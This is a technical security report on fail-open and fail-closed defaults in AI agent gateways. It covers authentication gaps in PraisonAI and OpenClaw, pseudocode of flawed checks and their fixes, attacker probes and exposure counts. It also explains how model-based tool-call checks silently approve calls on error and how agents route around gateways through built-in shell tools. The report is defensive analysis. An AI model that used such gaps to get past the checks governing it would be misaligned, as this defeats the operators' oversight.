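# Fail-open and fail-closed defaults in AI agent gateways: identity headers, dashboards and access control

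## What an agent gateway decides, and three ways it can fail open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step. The model picks a tool, such as a database query or a command that sends mail, reads the result and picks again. An agent gateway is a server between such agents and the tools, models and data they use. It authenticates callers, applies policy and forwards the calls that the policy permits. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven widely deployed gateways, says that in an organization without a gateway, each agent has to track server addresses, manage a separate credential for each server and adapt to every change a server's owner makes.

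A gateway will eventually receive a request it cannot assess, perhaps because nobody set a password, nobody wrote a rule for that tool, or the program that evaluates the rules has crashed. A gateway fails open if it allows the request when the check is absent, undecided or broken, and fails closed if it refuses. On a fresh installation, the outcome depends on the default, which is how the software behaves when the operator has set nothing. Some developers ship software with protections off and leave the operator to turn them on, which is called opt-in hardening.

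### Protocols and addresses

Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol by which agents find and call outside tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, and the agent calls one by sending a short structured message, often over HTTP. As *AIP* (2026) points out, the current specification includes an authorization scheme for protected servers, built on OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting programs limited access by token. A developer can still put up a server without any of it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026), a report on a gateway in production, describes monitoring servers that teams shipped with no authentication because they considered them "internal only". The report also says that the protocol defines what a tool call looks like and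 leaves open who may make it, which is too strong given the authorization scheme in the current specification.

An HTTP request carries headers, which are named fields that describe the request. The Authorization header commonly holds a bearer token, a credential that admits whoever presents it. An identity header, such as X-Forwarded-User, states who the caller is, and any program able to send a request can write any name into it. (A signed token is harder to forge, because a change to its contents breaks the signature.)

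Identity headers usually come from a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests and passes them on to the gateway. People sign in at the proxy, which then adds the header. This works only if every request has to go through the proxy and the proxy discards any identity header the outside caller supplied. It also means that every connection reaches the gateway from the proxy's network address, whoever sent the request.

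When a server program starts, it binds to an address that determines where it accepts connections. Programs on the same machine use the loopback address (127.0.0.1, or ::1 in IPv6) to reach each other, so a gateway bound to it accepts no connections directly from other machines. A gateway bound to 0.0.0.0 listens on all interfaces, so it also accepts connections from the office network, and from the internet if no firewall blocks them. Operators often choose 0.0.0.0 because a containerized program that listens only on loopback receives no traffic from outside its container.

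### One tool call, step by step

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a program that compiles a digest of a team's calendar every night, with no person present. The agent decides to call a calendar tool and sends the call to the gateway with the program's own credential.

The gateway first has to authenticate the caller. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of much of this vocabulary, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorization comes next and decides what an authenticated caller may do. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a design for an authorization gateway, frames the two steps as the questions of who is asking and whether this caller may perform this action. The gateway has to get both right. If nobody verified the name in the header, the gateway applies its policy to a name that may be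 false, and if it verified the name but has no policy, the night-time calendar program may delete mailboxes.

To decide whether a request is permitted, the gateway looks up the policy. In Kodathala's design, it checks in order whether the caller's role may use the tool, whether the arguments (file paths, web addresses or recipients) are acceptable, and whether the caller has exceeded a rate limit. The arguments matter as much as the tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run, which is routine maintenance with most numbers but causes an outage with zero.

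If the policy permits the call, the gateway attaches the real credential for the calendar system. Kumar and colleagues describe an arrangement for unattended programs in which administrators give the gateway this credential in advance and the agent never holds it. The gateway forwards the call and records the caller, what was called and its own decision.

Podala Narasimha's paper, an October 2026 reference architecture for running agents on the cluster software Kubernetes, assigns five functions to the gateway:

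1. It authenticates the calling agent and the user on whose behalf the agent acts.
2. It authorizes each call by tool and by arguments, through a separate policy engine.
3. It controls the supply of tools: it keeps a fingerprint of each tool's approved description and quarantines a server whose description changes.
4. It treats tool responses as untrusted input, limits their size and marks where they came from.
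5. It logs every call with its decision and caps the rate of calls.

The architecture comes from a single-author design study with no measurements of attack success or added delay, so this report uses it only to describe what a gateway is for. Most of the failures in the following sections fall under the first two functions.

### Why the gateway is a valuable target

An attacker who breaks into the gateway gets the credentials for every server behind it, whereas one who breaks into a calendar server gets only a calendar. In the deployment Kumar and colleagues describe, the gateway sits in front of dozens of servers. It also keeps the access tokens of employees who have signed in and gives each client only a session reference. This protects the tokens from a careless client but gathers them in one place. Kodathala makes the same trade-off deliberately, keeping secrets only on the gateway so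 that a hijacked agent has none to steal, and says plainly that a fully compromised gateway host defeats the design.

Attackers already target gateways. Kodathala cites a report that tampered builds of LiteLLM, one of the seven gateways compared by Zheng and colleagues, were downloaded about 47,000 times in the three hours they were on the public Python package index. An attacker may not need to tamper with the software, though. Most gateways come with a dashboard, which is a web interface for monitoring and configuring the gateway, and a programming interface behind it. Anyone who reaches an unprotected dashboard can often rewrite the policy the gateway enforces.

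A gateway also governs only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell and file tools still on, the model used those tools for the sensitive work and never called the gateway.

### Three meanings of "fail open"

Advisories and documentation use the phrase for three different situations, and a repair for one leaves the others untouched.

The first way is a missing credential: if nobody has configured a password or key, the gateway admits everyone. This often starts as a convenience for a developer trying the program on a laptop, who writes "if a key is set, compare it". If an operator later runs the program without setting a key, the comparison never happens.

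```text
open:    if configured_key is empty: admit(request)
closed:  if configured_key is empty: refuse(request)
```

The harm depends on the address the gateway binds to. Failing open on a loopback address admits other programs on the same machine, while failing open on 0.0.0.0 admits anyone who can reach the port.

With a missing rule, the gateway may know perfectly well who is calling. The policy just has no entry that matches the call.

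```text
open:    decision = rules.get(call, default = ALLOW)
closed:  decision = rules.get(call, default = DENY)
```

Growing installations normally have tools that no rule covers. Zheng and colleagues collected 11,118 tools from 251 MCP servers for their benchmark, an average of 44 per server, so connecting one more server may well add dozens of tools that no rule mentions. Kodathala's gateway fails closed by default. Fail-open behavior can also be harder to spot. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source agent systems and found one, the research assistant STORM, that has a model judge whether a user's topic is appropriate. The program requests "Yes." or "No." but tests only for a reply that begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

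In the remaining case, the check does not complete. A rule may exist and the caller may be genuine, but the component that should apply the rule to the caller returns an error or does not respond.

```text
open:    try: decision = check(call)   on error: decision = ALLOW
closed:  try: decision = check(call)   on error: decision = DENY
```

Weng and colleagues describe an example from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An optional component sends each proposed tool call to a model, which must return allow, deny or ask the user. The code returns "allow" if the reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the six paths through the function allow the call. Two later guards fail closed when a checker reports an error, but they never trigger because the component has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. A fail-closed check can therefore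 pass review and still have no effect.

The same researchers counted 146 cases of what they call fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems. That count overstates the danger because it includes harmless fallbacks. For example, the agent JARVIS takes any reply without a "yes" to mean that no tool is necessary. The researchers judged 23 of the 146 cases technically exploitable, and the missing check would have narrowed the attack in only one of those. These checks are also inside agents. An error in a gateway's check can do more harm because that check protects stored credentials.

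Some developers deliberately choose to fail open. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a set of small programs that inspect an agent's tool calls before they run. If one of them crashes, the surrounding software records the error and lets the call proceed, so that a bug in the checks does not block legitimate work. The design also fails open when a rule is missing, since a call that no check rejects goes through unchanged. This is reasonable for catching a model's mistakes, but a poor choice where an attacker might be able to provoke the crash.

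A system can deny requests that no rule covers and still allow requests when its policy engine fails. The sample policy in Podala Narasimha's architecture starts with a default decision of "not allowed", which covers the missing rule. That default applies only while the policy engine is running. If the engine does not answer, the gateway's own code determines the outcome, and the operator has to look for a different setting. Kubernetes separates the two cases in its admission checks, where a field named failurePolicy applies only to errors. Podala Narasimha's example sets it to "Fail", which refuses the request.

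### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The argument for failing closed is older than any of this software. Saltzer and Schroeder included fail-safe defaults among the eight design principles in their 1975 paper and credited the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. The principle is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A system denies access by default, and its protection scheme identifies the conditions for granting it.

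Their reason is that designers of a large system will make mistakes, because they will give some objects too little thought. If the mechanism works by granting permission, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, and somebody who needed access complains. If it works by listing exclusions, a mistake tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed because legitimate users can still work as before.

According to a table in Podala Narasimha's paper, agents may make direct changes, such as restarting a service, automatically in development environments. The paper's sample policy has a rule requiring human approval for restarts in production, but no rule for restarts in development. Because the policy's default is "deny", the engine would refuse a development restart, and the first engineer to try one would discover the omission. If the default had been "allow", the restart would have gone through as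 the table specifies, and nobody would have had a reason to check what else the missing rule let through.

Kodathala saw this kind of refusal in testing, when a strict list of known payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Completion of ordinary banking tasks fell from 100% to 80% on both models tested, a drop that was immediately visible in the results.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote the principle about rules. Extending it to the other two situations relies partly on another of their principles, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. They specify that this includes access during initialization and recovery as well as normal operation. A gateway that nobody has configured yet is in initialization, and one whose policy engine has crashed is waiting to recover.

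### When refusal does the harm

Refusing access can be unsafe. A fire door that locks when the power fails keeps intruders out but also traps people inside. Building engineers therefore use "fail-safe" for a lock that opens when the power fails, which is nearly the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates their principle with a shop's emergency exit. The two uses fit together in this example because the door has a separate default for each direction. Outsiders can never enter through it, but people inside can leave through it in an emergency.

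When a gateway fails closed, the usual harm is lost service. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that runs a model-based safety check on every tool call. If the engine behind the check goes down, the gateway denies all tool calls system-wide until the engine recovers. Anyone who can crash the engine can therefore stop all the work, and Saltzer and Schroeder themselves count preventing authorized use as a security violation. Failing closed also doesn't help when the check runs but returns a confident wrong answer, so *Governed MCP* relies on other safeguards for that case.

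With robots, the harm can be physical. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, fails closed for ordinary mission actions, including when the policy checker throws an error. It makes an exception for a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for human help, which the operator can authorize beforehand under a separate, narrow policy. A gateway operator could similarly authorize a call that halts a runaway job, and block every other call while the checker is down.

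## PraisonAI: a server shipped with authentication switched off

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for building teams of AI agents. The user describes the agents, their tasks and their tools in a workflow file called agents.yaml, and the framework runs them. It also includes small web servers that let other programs start the agents over a network. Strictly speaking, a gateway sits between agents and their tools, while these servers sit in front of the agents, but both must first authenticate the caller. In May 2026 the project disclosed that one of the servers accepted requests from anyone by default. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-44338 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and The Hacker News (2026) credits the researcher Shmulik Cohen with finding it.

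DepScope's *praisonai*, a package listing last updated on May 3, 2026, reports 32,520 weekly downloads for the framework. It also rates the package "safe to use" with no known vulnerabilities, because the flaw was not yet public.

### How the check let everyone in

OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), a database copy of the project's advisory, traces the flaw to a script called api_server.py, which the project describes as its legacy server. The script sets two values and defines a function that uses them. In outline:

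```text
AUTH_ENABLED = False
AUTH_TOKEN   = None

check_auth():
    if not AUTH_ENABLED: return True
    otherwise: compare the caller's bearer token with AUTH_TOKEN
```

The server's two protected endpoints, /agents and /chat, both rely on this function for authentication. It returns True before checking the request, so it never refuses anyone, even though someone reviewing the code would see an authentication check on each endpoint.

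This is the missing-credential case, except that setting a token would have changed nothing, because the function tests AUTH_ENABLED first. The developers had also hard-coded both values, so an operator who wanted authentication had to edit the source code.

The token comparison after the switch failed closed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), which covers nearly identical code in the project's deploy command, includes the comparison in full. With the switch on and no token set, that code refuses every caller, because nothing a caller can send equals Python's None. The server failed open because the developers put a switch in front of this check and left it off by default.

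The server could be exposed without any operator error. When someone starts the script directly, it listens on 0.0.0.0, port 8080, so anyone who installed the package and ran the script unchanged had an open server on every network the machine was attached to. An operator who followed the project's sample deployment file also had an open server, because the file recommended 0.0.0.0 together with `auth_enabled: false`. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, a report from the security company Sysdig, adds that the generated configuration gave no warning. The flaw affects versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and the project fixed it in 4.6.34.

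### What a caller could do

A request to /agents returned the name of the workflow file and a list of the agents. A request to /chat ran the workflow in agents.yaml as the operator had written it. The server checked that the request contained a message but ignored its content, so an outsider could start the workflow but could not tell the agents what to do.

The harm therefore depended on the workflow. If it summarized public news, a stranger could run it repeatedly and drive up the operator's bill with the model provider. If it posted to Slack or wrote to a database, each call would repeat that action. The caller also received whatever the workflow returned, which could expose sensitive information if the agents read internal documents. Clark says that PraisonAI workflows commonly give agents a shell, file access or a code interpreter. To steer those tools, an attacker would have needed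 another way to influence the agents, such as a web page that the workflow reads.

GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10, with a low impact on each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The later OSV record rates the same default in the deploy command at 9.8. It describes a server that runs agents on input supplied by the caller, with the operator's model keys in the program's environment. Both records cover the same missing check, but their scores differ because they are based on different assumptions about what an intruder could reach.

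### The first probe

Sysdig runs sensors at several cloud providers to measure how quickly attackers react to new advisories. According to Clark's timeline, GitHub published the PraisonAI advisory at 13:56:16 UTC on May 11, 2026. At 17:32:50, a scanner at a single cloud address made contact and checked general paths for exposed passwords and admin pages. It returned eight minutes later to look for AI software. It tried a PraisonAI version file and addresses that agent and MCP servers commonly use, and at 17:40:55 it requested /agents without a token, 3 hours, 44 minutes and 39 seconds after the advisory. Each pass took about 50 seconds and contained roughly 70 requests, all under the name CVE-Detector/1.0.

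The scanner never called /chat, so it triggered no workflow. Clark interprets the request as a validation step, in which a program lists vulnerable hosts for other tools to use later. That is plausible, but Clark reports no follow-up.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends partly on the definition. Reading the agent list without a token does use the flaw, though it reveals only a file name and a few labels. GCVE includes an entry from the KEVIntel threat feed that marks the flaw as successfully exploited, with 70% confidence. Someone who saw only that entry might well assume that an attacker had run an operator's agents.

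The four-hour figure also depends on which publication time is used. GCVE dates the CVE record to 13:35 UTC on May 8, three days before the advisory in Sysdig's timeline. The record linked to the project's own advisory, and within the hour the US cybersecurity agency CISA had tagged that link as containing exploit details. Measured from the CVE record, the probe came after about 76 hours. Sysdig's start time matches the time at which, according to OSV, GitHub finished reviewing the advisory for its central database. If the scanner's author was watching that database, four hours is the right figure, but the author may have seen the earlier record and had the whole weekend. Because the timeline doesn't show which happened, it only weakly supports Clark's conclusion that projects with unauthenticated defaults should expect attacks within single-digit hours.

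Clark also says 4.6.33 was the latest release when the advisory came out, which would mean every up-to-date installation was vulnerable. But the DepScope listing already showed 4.6.35 on May 3. Operators who upgraded promptly had a fixed version of the legacy server at least a week before the scanner arrived.

The server treats a request without a token as a success, so a stranger's call looks the same in its logs as a legitimate one. Clark recommends watching for requests without a token at the network's edge and checking the model provider's bills from May 11 onward.

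### The repair, and the flaws that followed

According to PraisonAI's documentation, the server that the deploy command creates has required a bearer token since version 4.6.34. If the operator has not set one, the program generates a random 32-byte token at startup and prints it to the terminal. The server also binds to 127.0.0.1 by default. An operator can still disable authentication or listen on all interfaces, but must choose each explicitly.

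The generated token removes much of the reason for shipping software with authentication off. A newcomer can copy it from the terminal instead of inventing a password or reading a security guide, and the server always has a credential. But upgrading breaks existing clients that send no token. The documentation offers a "quick fix" of two settings that turn authentication off and bind the server to 0.0.0.0 again, and it warns that this removes the protections. An operator who uses it could run a fixed version and be as exposed as before.

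The records disagree about when this repair reached the deploy command. The documentation says 4.6.34, while NVD's *CVE-2026-47393 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, says that versions before 4.6.40 still generated servers with authentication off. The OSV record for that flaw describes a test of 4.6.33 only, which tells us nothing about the six versions in dispute. Other parts of PraisonAI needed later versions anyway:

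| Component | How it failed open | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy API server (CVE-2026-44338) | Authentication switched off in the source code | 4.6.34 |
| Deploy command (CVE-2026-47393) | Generated servers with authentication off | 4.6.40 (4.6.34 in the documentation) |
| Call server (CVE-2026-47396) | Admitted everyone if no token was set | 4.6.40 |
| "serve agents" command (CVE-2026-55534) | Ignored the key the operator supplied | 4.6.58 |
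| Call server with authentication disabled (CVE-2026-61435) | Took its own address from the caller's request | 4.6.78 |

The call server was more dangerous than the legacy server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-466* says that it listened on 0.0.0.0 and, if no token was configured, let any caller read an agent's instructions, send it a message or remove it. The person who reported the flaw recommended refusing all requests until a token exists and requiring an explicitly unsafe flag to run without one. The part of PraisonAI that serves "recipes" had a similar problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3513* (2026), based on a test of version 4.6.48, reports that its authentication silently turned off when no secret was set.

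The May advisory had described the newer "serve agents" command as safer because it bound to the loopback address and accepted an API key, and Clark advised people to migrate to it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55534* (2026), from version 4.6.34 the command accepted the key but never checked it. An operator who migrated, set a key and relied on it when opening the server to the office network was running an unauthenticated service. The default address still protected operators who kept it. A test that sends a request without the key and expects a refusal would have caught the mistake.

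The last flaw in the table came from a safeguard meant to let operators disable authentication on the call server only while it was bound to the loopback address. Rapid7 explains that the code inferred this address from the Host header, in which the caller names the server it wants to reach, so a remote caller could write in a local address. The server could have read the address from its own configuration. Instead, it relied on a value supplied by the caller, as a gateway does when it accepts an unverified identity header.

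### How common are open agent services?

The number of PraisonAI servers that were reachable from the internet is unknown. Several groups have measured agent services more broadly, and most of them looked at MCP servers.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, for text typical of MCP traffic. They found 28,715 unique combinations of network address and port. They then sent each one the message that opens an MCP session and kept those that gave a valid reply, which left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

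Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or API key. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40% figure is a poor estimate of how many organizations have exposed something valuable. One server, however, exposed a company's real customer database, with more than 5,000 records including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The owners had meant that server to be internal, like the monitoring servers that Kumar and colleagues describe.

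A later step in the study suggests that the count of open servers is rough. Zhou and colleagues took 1,118 of the OAuth servers for closer testing and discarded 387 as redundant, for example because several addresses led to the same service. If duplicates are as common among the open servers, the number of separate open services is well below 3,233. The researchers also discarded 32 servers that advertised OAuth but required no authentication, which the count of open servers had missed. Using OAuth doesn't make a server safe either, since all 119 servers that the researchers could test fully had at least one flaw in how they used it.

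*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of the servers it tested lacked OAuth. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered addresses from eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, package indexes and public MCP directories. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla actively tested 414 of them. The 91.8% counts servers that require an API key together with those that admit everyone, so it is not the share without authentication. By the same measure, about 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample would also fail.

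The remaining gap may arise because Padilla looked in public directories, where developers list servers they want people to use. A server that searches published documentation doesn't need to authenticate its users. There is less obvious reason for a public service to give strangers a command shell. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls, though one inside a disposable sandbox can do much less harm than one on a company's production machine.

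Padilla also found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in the third run had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later, so a list of open servers goes out of date within days. Padilla attributes the disappearances to developers deploying quickly without a security review. But the servers could also have been short-lived demonstrations, or their owners could have taken them down because they were insecure. Nine of the servers that disappeared had critical flaws.

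Padilla reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints in total by May 2026. Elsewhere in the paper, Padilla attributes the figure to MCP registries, so it warrants some caution. It also includes all reachable servers, even those that require a credential.

The security company Intruder looked beyond MCP. In an article for The Hacker News, it says it used certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates issued to websites, to find just over 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services. The article doesn't give the overall share of these services that lacked authentication. Intruder also tested servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. It sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a connected model, and 31% replied. The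 other 69% weren't necessarily protected, since some may have been offline or broken.

Intruder also found more than 90 exposed instances of agent-building platforms, in sectors including government and finance, with their prompts and workflows open to change. One of these, a Flowise instance, hid its stored passwords from unauthenticated visitors, but according to Intruder those visitors could still have used the tools connected to the passwords. Intruder sells a service that finds such exposures, and it gave no comparison figures for its claim that AI infrastructure was worse than any other software it had investigated.

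All of these scans miss servers on internal networks, where an attacker or a hijacked agent might still reach them. They also cannot recognize a server that requires a key but still accepts the one printed in its documentation, a problem discussed below for LiteLLM. Nor do they show whether the owner of an open server chose to leave it open or never changed a setting. Intruder came closest to answering this by reading the source code of some of the projects it found, many of which ship with authentication off. Counts for a single product, such as those of exposed OpenClaw dashboards, are easier to connect to a particular default.

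## OpenClaw: a dashboard that trusted local connections

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, so that it can manage an inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* says the software engineer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and by the end of that week it had become OpenClaw. Reports from those days use all three names.

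OpenClaw's documentation page *Config basics* describes a common arrangement. One gateway, perhaps on a Raspberry Pi, holds the chat accounts and conversations. The owner's laptops and phones connect to it as "nodes" and provide tools such as a command shell or a camera. The gateway also serves a dashboard, the Control UI, on port 18789. The dashboard sends the gateway named calls, such as one that reads the configuration, over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time. Any other program that implements the protocol can send the same calls.

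In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched Shodan for the title of the dashboard's web page and found hundreds of control panels that anyone on the internet could reach (summarized in AppSec Adventures, *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls*, 2026). Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) gives the best public account of the code behind this, tracing two faults to the changes that fixed them. One fault was in what the gateway did when nobody had set a credential, and the other was in how it decided that a caller was on the same machine. The maintainers fixed both on January 26.

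### No password set, no password needed

The gateway works out an authentication mode from its configuration. In outline, the January 26 change was this:

```text
before: mode = the configured mode, if there is one
               else "password" if a password is set
               else "token"    if a token is set
               else "none"
```

after:  mode = the configured mode, if there is one
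               else "password" if a password is set
               else "token"
```

In the old version, an operator who configured nothing ended up in mode "none", and the gateway gave full access to every caller that reached it. The new version removes one word from a fallback, so the same operator ends up in token mode without a token. The gateway then refuses callers because it has no token to compare theirs with.

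The code change *fix: persist gateway token for local CLI auth* shows that the setup program once listed "Off (loopback only)" as the first option for gateway authentication, with the hint "Recommended for single-machine setups". The rationale for the old default was that the gateway listened on the loopback address unless configured otherwise, so only programs on the same machine could connect, and a password would have been something the owner had to copy and could lose. That reasoning holds only if every loopback connection comes from the owner.

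### How an outside visitor became a local one

Many people wanted to reach their assistant from a phone or from work, and they put a reverse proxy such as nginx, Caddy or Traefik on the same machine. Suppose a stranger at the address 203.0.113.7 visits such a site. Before the fix, the request traveled like this:

1. The proxy accepts the stranger's connection from the internet.
2. The proxy opens a second connection, to the gateway at 127.0.0.1, and adds an X-Forwarded-For header that gives the visitor's address as 203.0.113.7.
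3. The gateway has a setting, trustedProxies, for the addresses of proxies it should believe. The operator has left it empty, so the gateway disregards the header and takes the address of the connection itself, 127.0.0.1.
4. That is a loopback address, so the gateway marks the stranger as a local client and approves the connection automatically.

The gateway correctly ignored the header at the third step, since any caller can write one, but it then wrongly treated the proxy's address as the visitor's. Fogel and Cohen say that such connections bypassed authentication entirely. An operator who had set a strong password could therefore still be exposed, and the first repair would not have helped.

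O'Reilly reported the fault, and the maintainers changed the test for a local client:

```text
before: local = is_loopback(client_address)

after:  from_unknown_proxy = the request has a forwarding header
                             and the connection's address
                             is not in trustedProxies
        local = is_loopback(client_address)
                and not from_unknown_proxy
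```

When the stranger's request arrives now, the gateway detects a forwarding header on a connection from 127.0.0.1, which is not on its list of trusted proxies. It treats the request as forwarded by an unknown proxy and stops treating the visitor as local. The gateway checks only whether the header is present, not what it contains. Since its presence can only remove local status, a caller gains nothing by forging one.

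| How the request arrives | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from a program on the same machine | Local | Local |
| Through a listed proxy that passes on the visitor's address | Remote | Remote |
| Through an unlisted local proxy that adds a forwarding header | Local | Remote |
| Through a local forwarder that adds no header | Local | Local |

The last row follows from the code and is a real gap. A forwarder that copies raw traffic adds no headers, and nginx adds this one only if configured to. The gateway can't simply refuse such connections, because legitimate ones look identical. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that the project recommends an SSH tunnel for remote access, and traffic from an SSH tunnel also arrives from the loopback address with no forwarding header. The SSH server has already authenticated the owner in that case, but the gateway can't distinguish that connection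 from one forwarded without authentication.

The project has since made the behavior in the third row even stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway that uses a token or password now rejects requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine and returns an error with the instruction to set trustedProxies. An operator who forgets the setting finds out within minutes because the site doesn't work. Before the January fix, the site worked without the setting, so the operator saw no error.

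Once operators fill in the setting, the gateway reads the visitor's address from the X-Forwarded-For header. The documentation tells them to have the proxy overwrite any such header it receives, because a proxy that appends to the existing value would pass along whatever the outside caller had put there.

Other parts of OpenClaw also trusted local connections. Its integration with BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage, accepted incoming messages without authentication if they came from a loopback address. CVE Reports' *GHSA-XC7W-V5X6-CC87* (2026), published on February 17, describes the same failure behind a proxy or tunnel. Nine days later, Luz's *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (2026), a report from Oasis Security, described an attack that needed no proxy. Because the owner's web browser runs on the same machine as the gateway, a hostile web page open in it can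 try to connect to the gateway from a loopback address. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the gateway limits repeated failed logins from browsers even on loopback, where it exempts other local programs from lockouts.

### What an open dashboard gives away

A stranger who finds an open chat window has to go through the model to get a key or run a command, and the model may refuse or misunderstand the request. Dashboard calls bypass the model and go straight to the gateway's own code.

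The most damaging call was config.get, which returned the gateway's configuration. According to Fogel and Cohen, this included, in plain text, the owner's Anthropic and OpenAI keys, the gateway's own token and password, and the credentials for connected Telegram, Discord and Slack accounts. They traced the code back to its first version and found that it had never hidden any of these. The developers had assumed that anyone who reached this call had authenticated and was allowed to see everything. Many administrative tools are built on that assumption, which leaves the login as the only protection.

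If an operator installed the January fixes but changed nothing else, a stranger who had already called config.get could still sign in with the stolen gateway token. The stolen provider keys would also work from anywhere, without the gateway. Fogel and Cohen advise operators to revoke credentials they are not actively using, but the credentials in use matter most here, and anyone whose dashboard was open should replace those too. The last step in the project's checklist for replacing a gateway token is to confirm that the old one no longer works.

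Another call, chat.history, returned whole conversations. Fogel and Cohen suggest that this may be worse than exposing keys, and for a personal assistant they are probably right. An owner can replace a key in a few minutes but can't make months of messages about health, money or work private again.

Constantinescu (2026), in the security company Bitdefender's article *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, says that someone with access to the control panel could also impersonate the owner, insert messages into conversations and take data out through connected services. A few exposed instances reportedly let strangers run commands on the host machine, some with elevated privileges. PraisonAI's legacy server gave outsiders far less control.

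According to OpenClaw's documentation, the shared token or password still gives a client full permissions through the HTTP interface, even if the client asks for narrower ones. Operators who want to separate users can run separate gateways or use one of the modes that identify each person.

### Pillar's honeypot

Fogel and Cohen also set up a honeypot on port 18789 to find out who was looking for these gateways. A honeypot is a decoy server that imitates a real one and records what visitors do. The first probes arrived within minutes.

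In the longer sessions, visitors first checked that the server was running and was really a Clawdbot gateway. They then requested lists of agents, conversations, models and connected devices. After that, they tried to read the configuration and chat history or to run commands. Requests for the list of nodes made up 16% of all traffic, which the researchers interpret as interest in moving from the gateway to the owner's other machines. Some visitors requested an old version of the protocol, apparently hoping to find a gateway without the recent fixes.

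This is good evidence that people were probing for Clawdbot within days of it becoming popular, and that some of them knew its protocol, but it doesn't show much more. Pillar ran one honeypot, and its article lists seven source addresses, one of which sent 67% of the traffic. The 16% could largely come from one person's script, and Fogel and Cohen say that this address probed heavily for nodes. They don't give the total number of requests or say how long they observed the traffic. Pillar also sells security products for AI systems.

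Some of the article's conclusions go beyond its data. It says that every method the attackers probed has a handler in the source code, and that the attackers must have read that source. The five methods it tabulates do have handlers. But the researchers' own audit established that the gateway doesn't have the method used in the attempts to run commands, so those attempts could not have worked on any Clawdbot gateway. The researchers think the attempts came from a broader scanning kit aimed at a flaw in another product, gemini-mcp-tool, with Clawdbot file paths added.

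Anyone can also learn the right names without reading the source, by installing the software, opening its dashboard and watching which calls it makes. One visitor identified itself as the official dashboard, in a browser set to Chinese, and the researchers read this as an attempt to blend in. It could equally have been someone pointing the real dashboard at the honeypot to see what was there. The attempts to use an old protocol show only that somebody was looking for unpatched gateways, although the article suggests they found some.

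CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw 9,993 IP addresses probing port 18789 on March 31 and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

### How many dashboards were exposed?

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from a few hundred to 135,000. Much of the spread is due to growth, and the rest to differences in method. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Two other security companies, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, published totals in February. Bitsight's total appears in Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and SecurityScorecard's first figures appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw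 Instances*.

| Date (2026) | Instances | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Hundreds | O'Reilly: page title, on Shodan |
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys: page title |
| January 27 to February 8 | More than 30,000 | Cruz: everything seen over the period |
| February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine: instances on 28,663 addresses |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts: the company's own scans |
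| March 31 | 63,070 | Censys data, in CyberDesserts: software fingerprint on four ports |

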